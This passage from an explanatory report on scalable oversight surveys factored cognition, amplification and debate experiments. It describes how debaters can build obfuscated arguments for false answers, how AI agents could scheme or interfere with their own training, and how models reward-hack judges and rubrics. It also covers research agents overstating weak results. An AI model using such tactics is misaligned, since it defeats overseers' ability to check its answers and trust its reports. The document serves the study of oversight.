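An expert also can't quote something that isn't in the text. Another false claim was that a critic was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite China's ban. The subclaims said that the critic had emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Both subclaims seem to support the claim, but the critic was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. No quotation could directly expose this gap, and the judges didn't notice it. Judges overlooked missing evidence of this kind in eight of the nine false claims that passed.

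The procedure also rejected 12 true claims at this setting. In half of these cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. Ought's example is a paragraph from a film review about Ruth, a decent woman who puts up with one small cruelty after another. She deals with a racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic behind a truck that spews smoke, and meets a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of the new book she is reading. Each sentence alone gives little evidence of whether the film is good, but anyone who reads the whole paragraph can tell that the critic likes it.

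Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, and they could if one worker read the whole paragraph and reported that its tone was warm. But the paragraph is about 750 characters long, several times the length of the quotations that the judges saw, and dividing it further would remove the evidence. Similarly, a translator may need to see a whole conversation to notice a polite disagreement. How small a piece of work can be depends on how widely the author has spread the meaning.

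Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections. The experts were Ought employees who knew what the experiment was for. Many judges saw several steps from the same tree, although Ought excluded judgements from people who said this had influenced them. These are further reasons not to read much into the exact figures.

### Summaries of whole books

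OpenAI's 2021 book project was much larger and used a language model, a version of GPT-3, instead of human workers. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time. The books were mostly novels and averaged more than 100,000 words, so the model couldn't read one in a single pass.

A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This continued until one summary covered the whole book, usually after three rounds of combining. The model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to give it some context.

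People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two summaries it had produced. They compared each summary only with the text the model had received, so a person judging a late stage read summaries rather than the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that the time spent on about 100,000 of these small judgements and examples would have been enough to summarise at most 2,000 whole books.

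The researchers describe the project as a version of iterated amplification, but it left out two of the difficult parts. A fixed program divided the books, so nobody had to choose good subquestions. They also didn't distil the process into a model that could summarise a book directly.

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model couldn't have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, which some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They contained many of the important events but often read like a list, without the connections a person would make. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president.

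The clearest example of missing context comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". As with the activists, this is a reasonable reading of the passage alone. The mistake is serious because whoever combines the summaries later will believe he proposed.

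Other losses occur even when every passage summary is accurate. In a mystery, a detail in an early chapter may turn out to matter only at the end, after the model has left it out. Resentment between two characters may build through dozens of small remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues concluded that dividing the task "could be fundamentally limiting" for such books. The ratings fit this explanation, although the sample was small. Only six of the 40 books were non-fiction, but they received five of the seven highest average scores. Facts in a history book are often useful on their own, while an event in a novel may get most of its meaning from what happens elsewhere in the book.

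A side experiment suggests that part of the problem is that workers aren't told what their work is for. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and film scripts and checked whether the model's final summaries answered them. Ordinary summaries clearly answered 10. When the researchers included the question at every stage, so that the model could look for the answer in each passage, the summaries answered 29. This is a large gain from adding one sentence to each task, although the researchers did the scoring themselves and had to repeat the entire process for each question, which took a lot of computation. A self-contained task may therefore need to include its purpose as well as the facts, which makes the subquestion longer, less independent and harder to check.

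People rated full-book summaries much lower than the individual stages, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary. They also agreed less about which summary was better when the text they worked from was incoherent, so early mistakes made later training less reliable.

Wu and colleagues considered letting people and the model go back to the original book whenever a summary was confusing. They thought this might have reduced the errors, but GPT-3 couldn't take in enough text and the software would have become more complicated. Later models can read a whole novel at once, so some of these failures were due to the limits of models in 2021. The same problem still arises with any material too large for one person or model to read.

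### What small trials can show

Ought called its 2018 trials exploratory, meaning it wanted to improve its methods and didn't expect to find substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Andreas Stuhlmüller, its chief executive, agreed with a commenter that the early trials were small and had used people who already knew the research. He thought larger trials would be necessary, starting with paid contractors.

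Wentworth thinks anyone with experience of real companies would have expected the relay to fail. A researcher who argued against him had expected it too, predicting before anyone had played that the relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person on a particularly hard puzzle, because explaining something is difficult even between two copies of yourself. The same researcher was still hopeful about amplification, because it relies on a much larger tree than a few dozen people can build. If each worker can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of training approximate a tree with 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰. On this view, amplification could work even if no group of people with a few minutes each ever solves the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of them has read.

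If both sides expect a trial to fail, its failure does little to settle the argument. Suppose you give amplification a 50% chance of working at full scale. You expect a small trial to fail 95% of the time if amplification can work at that scale, and 99% of the time if it can't. A failure then lowers your estimate only to 49%, while a success would raise it to 83%. Ought chose its tasks for a similar reason, looking for hard cases where success would support an argument for safety rather than cases where failure would rule the method out.

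Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He argued that anyone can claim a failing scheme will work at some enormous size, so there needs to be a separate reason to believe it. The trials support him if the extra workers only cut the material into smaller pieces. Dividing *Pride and Prejudice* into 2,000 passages instead of 200 would produce more mistakes like the false proposal. A larger tree is more useful if workers can ask for missing context. H could ask what was happening just before someone requested the character's hand, but the program that divided the books couldn't. H would first have to suspect that the obvious reading was wrong.

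Wentworth also complained that a popular introductory course on AI safety left out the relay but covered two papers with fairly good results, in which the researchers had picked tasks that were easy to divide and fixed the division in advance. The book project calls for the same caution, since its division was also fixed, although the researchers chose novels because they expected them to be hard.

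We could learn more about very large trees from trials that measured whether results improve with depth. Steady improvement from one level to five would be some reason to expect further improvement at ten, even if the five-level results were still poor. Ought hoped to show this, and expected that a five-level tree could handle many more claims than a two-level one. But it only compared one level with two, and couldn't distinguish their results.

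### What became of Ought's programme

Ought expanded its trials after 2018. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week on its experiments. The film-review results came out three months later with a long list of planned improvements, including deeper trees, settings fixed in advance and a simpler task, perhaps arguments about arithmetic, to find out why the judges disagreed so much. The only comment on Evans's announcement was an unanswered one from Wei Dai, who later asked whether this had been the last update, since he could find nothing newer, and what that implied about the method.

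Ought turned to Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise scientific papers, which it considered an application of factored cognition. By August 2022 more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month, according to *ama ought*. Someone asked in that session whether anyone apart from Elicit was still researching factored cognition. One staff member wasn't sure, but others named researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in working on it.

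## Combining the answers to subquestions

On an open-ended question, H may have to combine dozens of replies of uneven quality, some of which depend on each other. The combined answer can then be wrong even if H divided the question sensibly and nearly every reply was right.

### Small errors in a long chain

If an answer depends on n steps that must all be right, and each step fails independently with probability e, the answer is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising it to 90% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per step. Ought's film-review procedure had this form, since it accepted a claim only if every step passed.

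In an early test of factored cognition, the research group EleutherAI measured how quickly accuracy falls on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The model had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. In one version, the prompt contained ten worked examples, and the model wrote out every intermediate line, starting from the innermost bracket. In the other, the prompt contained ten problems with only their answers, and the model had to answer immediately.

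| Levels of nesting | Correct, step by step | Correct, answering at once | Malformed step-by-step responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 4.50% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 25.75% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 46.25% |

Writing out the steps helped at every level. The extra computation that a longer response allows doesn't fully explain this, since padding the short version with blank space made the results slightly worse. But a single wrong line often made the final answer wrong. If each level had reduced accuracy by the same proportion as the first, the model would have scored about 44% at two levels and 29% at three. It scored lower because the individual steps also became harder. At three levels, nearly half of the responses had the wrong number of steps or lines that weren't valid arithmetic, mostly because of unbalanced brackets. The formula overestimated accuracy here because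 e grew with n.

In a second test, each function called the previous one twice, so the number of steps grew exponentially with depth. Accuracy fell from 22% at one level to 5.7% at two and 0.9% at three. Current models can do such sums easily, but even a low error rate causes failures when the chain is long enough. A worker who makes one mistake per 10,000 steps on average will complete a 10,000-step chain without a mistake about 37% of the time.

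### Voting on each step

H can reduce these errors by giving each step to three workers and taking the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are, which happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³. For an error rate of 1% this is about 0.03%, and a chain of 100 steps is then right about 97% of the time instead of 37%. This takes three times as much work and requires workers who are already fairly good. If each worker is wrong 10% of the time, the chain is right only about 6% of the time even with three votes per step.

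Voting takes much more work if a step is a whole branch of the tree. If three workers answer every question at each of six levels, and each worker asks their own subquestions, the tree has 3⁶, or 729, times as many leaves. Voting takes less work once X can answer a branch in one call.

H also needs answers that can be counted or averaged. For example, H can take the middle of three estimates of a construction cost. But if the answers are three paragraphs about how a city will change around a new line, H has to judge which of them agree and which is best, and may get this wrong too.

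Finally, voting doesn't correct mistakes that the workers share, and copies of one model are likely to share many. Suppose half of the 1% comes from mistakes that every worker would make on the same steps. Three votes almost eliminate the other half, but the chain is still right only about 60% of the time, and more votes hardly raise this.

### Subanswers that share an error

The same limit applies when H averages several estimates of one quantity. If each of n estimates has variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent estimates that the n correlated ones are worth:

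m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. As more estimates are added, that number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so even a thousand are worth fewer than two. With a correlation of 0.1, ten estimates are worth about 5.3 independent ones, and the limit is ten.

In the transit comparison, the branches on passengers, ticket income and crowding might all use a forecast that the city will grow by 20%. If the city doesn't grow, all three answers will be wrong, but H may take their consistency as confirmation. The workers can't warn H, because each sees only one branch. H will learn that the answers share a forecast only if the workers state which one they used, and that makes every reply longer.

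### Safety assessments built from correlated research

Bowkis and colleagues examine this problem in a case where a mistake could be catastrophic. In their scenario, AI agents research whether the next, more capable agent is safe, and someone combines the results into an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Scientists usually correct such estimates when later results contradict them, but an overly optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous agent before anyone notices the mistake.

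Dividing the assessment into subquestions doesn't remove the need for judgement. One subquestion might be about an experiment on a model organism, which is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study it. H must judge how much the experiment reveals about the new agent. Experts may disagree about this, but amplification and debate rely on one person being able to judge each piece clearly and correctly. If H overrates the experiment, any assessment based on it may be invalid. Dividing the assessment still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

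The assessment can be wrong even when H has judged every piece correctly. Suppose the agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the new agent isn't scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Bowkis and colleagues point out that H will greatly underestimate the risk if H treats the papers as independent.

A rough calculation shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% before the papers, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent isn't scheming. Ten independent papers would put the odds against scheming at 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are not evidence either way and the chance of scheming is still 50%. The overall chance is then about 5%, roughly 3,000 times higher than in the first calculation. This mistake is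 possible even if every paper correctly stated that its result depends on the theory. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely change the estimate, while a good test of the theory could change it a lot.

H may not know what the papers have in common. A shared technique is easy to spot, but agents also share weights and training data, and human reviewers share biases. A single value of r can't describe all of this, because pieces of evidence can depend on each other as a group even if no two of them are correlated. For example, knowing how one of two fair coins landed doesn't help predict whether they match, but knowing how both landed settles it. The dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, all the papers that assumed this was impossible fail at once.

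H could base the assessment on a few decisive papers. This would leave fewer dependencies to work out, but H would have to trust whoever chose the papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead produce a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and the studies would be scored on how well it did. Safety engineers use Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but people can only map the dependencies they know about.

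Bowkis and colleagues conclude that no existing scalable oversight method combines correlated probabilities satisfactorily. Debate mostly avoids the problem by turning a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is true. Their case is theoretical, and they don't measure how correlated the work of AI agents is. But the arithmetic shows that even a small chance of a shared failure can outweigh everything else in the assessment.

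### False arguments whose error nobody can find

Deductive arguments avoid some of the trouble with probabilities, but they can hide an error. *Debate update* (2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, with other people as judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer, with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

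Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A debater who claims that it is prime can split the possible factors into two ranges and say that neither range contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't say which without learning something about the factors that nobody knows. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges. Once there are thousands of them, almost every statement that a range contains no factor is true, so a spot check will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

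There is a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false answer F, choose a related claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and make two statements:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these statements is wrong. The second is wrong if A is true, and the first is wrong if A is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which to attack. The debater can then split each statement in the same way, which doubles the number of statements but leaves exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and checking one at random finds the error about 0.1% of the time. If H treated each statement as independent, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false, H would give this unsound argument a 37% chance of being sound.

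A judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote two partial honest arguments about physics. Each had about 30 statements with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement for the honest side to win. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument must contain an error somewhere, which is what an honest opponent says about an obfuscated one. Almost every step in the obfuscated argument is right, so a judge who checks a few steps will probably find no error in either argument.

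Barnes and Christiano doubted that the prime number example would fool anyone in practice, since a judge can learn that factors are hard to find. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. However, they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors, so their debates don't show how common the problem is.

According to a reply in the discussion of Barnes and Christiano's post, the equivalent in iterated amplification is a division that includes questions X can't answer. H may not be able to tell the resulting tree, which gives a wrong answer, from a good tree without unpacking both completely. This can happen even when H and X are both honest. H might ask about a thousand ranges of factors, and X might answer "no factor here" each time because that is nearly always right.

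Barnes and Christiano concluded that a large argument can be trusted only if it is still small enough for random checks to find an error, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many errors. They thought many important decisions had no argument of either kind. Long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% sure of something, but the expert may be unable to write an argument in which a layperson can check every step.

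### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which nobody has to find the error. One model, the prover, argues for an answer. A second model, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to claims.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely the claim is to be true.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
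3. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. This subclaim becomes the new claim, and the prover divides it in turn.
4. In the last round, a human judges the claim directly.

The prover wins a bet if the estimator's next set of probabilities (or, in the last round, the human's verdict) moves in the predicted direction, and loses otherwise. The stakes rise from round to round, so a late win can make up for earlier losses.

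Suppose an obfuscated argument has four subclaims and exactly one is false, but neither model can identify which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, so on average it gains nothing. Betting that 75% is too high also gains nothing on average, so the prover could come out ahead only if it could identify the false subclaim.

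The estimator needs to consider the subclaims in combination because they depend on each other. If it treated the four as independent, its estimates would imply a 32% chance that the argument was sound, even though it rated the conclusion almost certainly false. The prover could bet on this contradiction. The estimator avoids it by stating that exactly one subclaim is false. Barnes and Christiano had used a similar rule in their debates for two claims that couldn't both be true. Giving each a 50% chance would suggest a 25% chance that both were true, so they had the debater state how likely the second claim was if the first was true.

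Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover strategy, there is an estimator that keeps the average reward for false answers close to zero. This estimator doesn't need much more computing power than the prover if each round has only a few subclaims. Each additional subclaim doubles the number of combinations and multiplies the proof's bound on the estimator's computation by about eight. The proof shows that such an estimator exists, but not that ordinary training will find it.

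### Arguments that survive a few errors

An honest prover must also be able to win, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that the prover can answer all the subclaims correctly and that the division is stable, meaning that small errors in the subanswers have only a limited effect on the combined answer. A division is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most probability ε of being wrong, the combined answer has at most probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated.

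In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. An error rate of 1% per step then gives no guarantee, because the errors could fall on a different step each time and spoil every answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two-thirds do. Errors would have to affect a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, to overturn this claim, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

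Without stability, an estimator could be badly wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each subclaim, which would leave an honest prover with almost nothing to bet on. Stability also reduces the number of debates training needs. With five subclaims per round and six rounds, someone who followed branches at random would need about 15,600 debates to expect to find one error. If the division is stable with ρ equal to 2, training needs on the order of 64 debates to get a useful signal.

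The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe choice, because the protocol can't tell which unstable arguments are correct. Mathematical proofs are unstable, since one wrong step can ruin the whole proof. The researchers suggest checking proofs by computer and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. It is still unknown how many real problems have stable arguments, so the worry remains that important decisions may have none.

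Stability limits the damage from correlated errors, but it doesn't make a conclusion drawn from several doubtful papers nearly certain. Suppose a conclusion is true if more than half of ten papers are right, and each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the conclusion almost certainly holds. If they can be correlated in any way, stability guarantees only that the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. In 2026, Bowkis and co-authors, including Geoffrey Irving, who worked on this protocol, wrote that combining correlated evidence is still an unsolved problem.

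The first version of the main theorem defined stability in a way that made the proof fail. Three researchers who later joined the project found the mistake and fixed it in a version dated July 2026. The proof also assumes the human's verdicts in the last round are correct, so it gives no guarantee if the human is systematically wrong.

### First attempts at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate, which they say nobody had done before. They used small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and questions about long reading passages. A larger model took the place of the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the main experiment, and the prover barely changed during training. The prover also often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

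Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the rewards in the theory and what models learn in practice, but they don't think it refutes the protocol. The models' small size could explain much of the failure. If the prover can't divide a question sensibly and the estimator can't judge the pieces, the experiment is a weak test of the debate's rules. Their debates were also shallow and didn't include deliberately obfuscated arguments.

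Training with debate has worked better elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports experiments in which a language model judged answers to mathematics problems. When the researchers trained one model directly on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. Training two models to debate in front of the judge reduced this effect. The researchers could see the difference only because the problems had known answers, since on an open-ended task they would have seen the judge's scores rise in both cases.

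## Which tasks language models can divide today

In the trials by Ought and OpenAI between 2018 and 2021, people or a fixed program decided how to divide the task. Language models now do much of the dividing themselves, and researchers have compared the results with those of a single model. The gain from dividing a task depends mostly on the kind of task.

### Debugging a division by hand

At first, people decided how to divide a task, and language models only carried out the steps. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought did this for its research assistant, Elicit. To answer a question about a scientific paper, Elicit picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant, and a language model answered from that paragraph alone. The developers tested this on papers for which they already had the correct answers. When an answer was wrong, they read a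 record of every step, found the one that had failed, and divided it further or reworded its instructions. Then they tested the new version and repeated the process.

One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo. The original version got 14 trials wrong. All 14 had used a placebo, but Elicit hadn't found the clearest statement of this. The developers tried copying their own reasoning, which was to list the groups in the trial and check whether any received a placebo. They also had the model check every paragraph for a placebo and combined the answers. Almost all of the improvement came from checking every paragraph.

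| Question about the paper | Original version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment have? | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers (the QASPER dataset) | 38% | 69% |

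Some test sets were small, with only 20 trials for the placebo descriptions. A simple rule that looked for words like "placebo" and "open-label" answered the first question correctly 94% of the time, so that question hardly needed a language model. The same rule described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

Extra steps could also make the answers worse. Better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy on the treatment question from 53% to 61%, but when the developers had the model choose again from the selected paragraphs, accuracy fell to 54%. Correct subanswers don't guarantee a correct answer either. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues in which models got about 40% of questions wrong even after answering all the subquestions correctly.

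### A million moves with a known strategy

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution is recursive. To move 20 disks, you move the top 19 to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, and then move the 19 on top of it. This takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Language models that had to write out the whole solution could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

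In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake by using a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because their reasoning was often confused.

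If a model makes one mistake in every thousand moves, it will make about a thousand mistakes in this puzzle. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts the chance of any mistake to about 0.1%, as long as the errors are independent. They weren't completely independent here, since a few moves were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

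The prompt included the strategy, so somebody had already done the hardest part of H's job. Meyerson and colleagues supplied it to separate execution (following a plan) from insight (coming up with one). They also knew the correct move at every step, which let them measure the error rate before the full run. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying long numbers, they had models propose ways to split the problem and vote on the proposals. They call the results promising, but leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or can be divided only in ways that would take too much computation to find.

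### Long inputs

In Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the model itself chooses how to divide the input. The input, which may be millions of words long, stays outside the model as a variable in a programming environment. The model's first prompt contains little more than the input's length and opening. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send them to copies of itself or to a smaller model. A few lines of code can loop over the pieces, making thousands of calls and storing the answers. Unlike the program in OpenAI's book project, the model can also go back and read more of the text if a passage is unclear.

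One large gain was on 20 questions that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a dataset. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. It scored 58.0 with calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and 76.0 with up to three levels of calls. A version that could run code but couldn't call other models scored 43.9, so running code accounts for much of the gain.

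On another test, the model had to answer questions from 1,000 documents, which together were far too long for GPT-5 to read at once. The recursive version scored 91.3% with calls to another model and 88.0% without them. An ordinary coding agent that could search the documents as files did better, at 94.0%. For finding facts in a large collection, searching mattered more than delegating.

More levels of calls didn't always help. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, accuracy on a task of labelling and counting entries fell from 48% with one level to 26% with two. The model often made mistakes in its code, and with more levels its copies made them too. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduced the method with two other open models, also reports redundant calls, malformed output and long delays.

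Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on difficult reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other. Its overall score rose from 38.7% alone to 50.6% with the recursive method, but results varied widely by subject. In chess it rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, perhaps partly because the model could run code. In mathematics it fell from 26.0% to 5.6%, and in computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, these two scores rose to 32.0% and 46.0%, higher than the model achieved alone. GPT-5.2 could therefore carry out a useful division in both subjects, but it usually needed someone to suggest one, and on an open-ended task there may be nobody who can.

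### Searching in parallel

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that researches questions on the web using agents, which are language models that can use tools repeatedly. A lead agent plans the research and gives parts of it to subagents, which search at the same time. The lead agent reads their findings, starts more searches if necessary, and combines the results.

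A system with Claude Opus 4 leading and Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searches scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searched one step at a time and failed. The task is easy to divide by company because an agent can look up one company's board without knowing any other's.

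The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. On a public test of finding obscure information, token use explained 80% of the variation in Anthropic's results. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reading more rather than from dividing the question well.

The lead agent needed careful instructions from people to delegate well. In an early version it gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic then had the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits to the task. It also wrote rules for how many subagents to use, because early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple question.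 Anthropic still considered the design a poor fit for tasks where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other.

### Parallel and sequential tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups on six tests. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave the groups and the single agents similar computing budgets. In one arrangement, a lead agent divided the work among others and combined their results, much as H does. In the other three, the agents worked separately, discussed the task among themselves, or discussed it among themselves under a lead agent. The table shows a single agent's average score and the relative change when a group did the work.

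| Task | One agent | Change with a lead agent | Best and worst of the four arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +81% and +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | about 0% | +9% and −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | +6% and −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% and −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3% | −2% and −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −39% and −70% |

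Across all the tests and arrangements, the average change was −0.3%. In the financial analysis, one agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's filings and a third looked at its operations. In the Minecraft tasks, steps depended on earlier ones. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. In a group, one agent was assigned to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

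The equal budgets make this a fairer test of dividing work than Anthropic's comparison, but harsher than iterated amplification requires. Agents that used tokens on messages had fewer left for thinking. In amplification, each copy of X can use as much computation as X would use alone, so some of the losses in Minecraft might disappear. H could also ask for the steps one at a time and wouldn't have to invent work for three agents.

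Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent's score was above about 45%. The single agent's score can't fully explain the groups' losses, because single agents scored higher on office tasks than in Minecraft, yet groups lost much less on the office tasks. The full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results on data it hadn't seen. But if the pattern holds more widely, it could be a problem for amplification, which relies on several copies of X continuing to do better than one as X improves.

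### Dividing the evaluation

People can also divide the work of judging an answer. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer, and it can be a tree in which each broad requirement splits into smaller ones that a judge can mark as met or not met. A program then combines the marks into a score. PaperBench, an OpenAI test of whether agents can reproduce published machine learning research, uses such trees. Developers can also use a rubric's score as a reward in training, even when a question has no single correct answer.

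Anthropic used a language model with a rubric to grade its research system. The model checked whether the claims matched their sources, whether the citations supported those claims, whether the answer covered everything the user asked for, how good the sources were, and whether the agent had used its tools sensibly. Anthropic tried dividing these criteria among several judges, but a single judge that graded everything in one call was more consistent and agreed better with people. The method worked especially well on questions with a clear answer, which the judge could check. This is one company's experience with one product, but it suggests that dividing the criteria among judges doesn't necessarily improve the judgement.

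Human testers noticed problems that the automated tests had missed. For example, early versions of the system preferred websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs.

A rubric can cover only what its author thought of, so a comparison of two transit systems can meet every criterion and still leave out the trains' effect on hospital scanners. This is less of a problem when the task is to reproduce a published paper, because the people who wrote the paper know what the work involved and PaperBench's developers could ask them. It remains a problem for new research, since nobody yet has that knowledge.

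The score may also fail to reflect how the items relate to each other. Suppose a rubric for a machine learning experiment has 20 items of equal weight, and the experiment fails only one, because some of the test data were also in the training data. It scores 95%, although the main result may be worthless. The rubric's author could make that item compulsory, but would have to foresee every such mistake. Other items still require expert judgment. A program can check that a paper compares its method with an earlier one, but an expert has to decide whether the comparison is fair.

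Training on a rubric also encourages a model to meet the criteria in the easiest way available. The scores could then rise while the answers got worse, as happened with the judge in Google DeepMind's experiments. Ought's keyword rule, for example, would do very well on an item about whether a trial used a placebo, but it usually couldn't identify what the placebo was. If the rubric included only that item, a model that had learned the rule would appear to understand the paper.

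This evidence is indirect, because neither example involved training on a rubric. A better test would train a model on rubric scores and have experts who haven't seen the rubric grade its answers. If the rubric scores rose but the experts' grades didn't, the model would have learned to satisfy the rubric rather than to do the task better.

### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions that had not been divided into smaller tasks and had no measurable target. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for computing, and web access to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who had written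 the original paper then graded the agent's paper.

The original researchers had spent months on the same questions and could judge the agents' work in detail. Ordinary peer review would have been a less reliable test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

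The agents did all the engineering without human help, but neither made substantial progress on its research question. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The agents started well, with ideas close to those of the original researchers. But they tested these ideas on small datasets put together by hand or generated, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They finished with hours left and more than half of the model credit unspent. So the agents could find reasonable first steps and carry them out, but they were poor at judging whether a step had answered anything and what to do if it hadn't.

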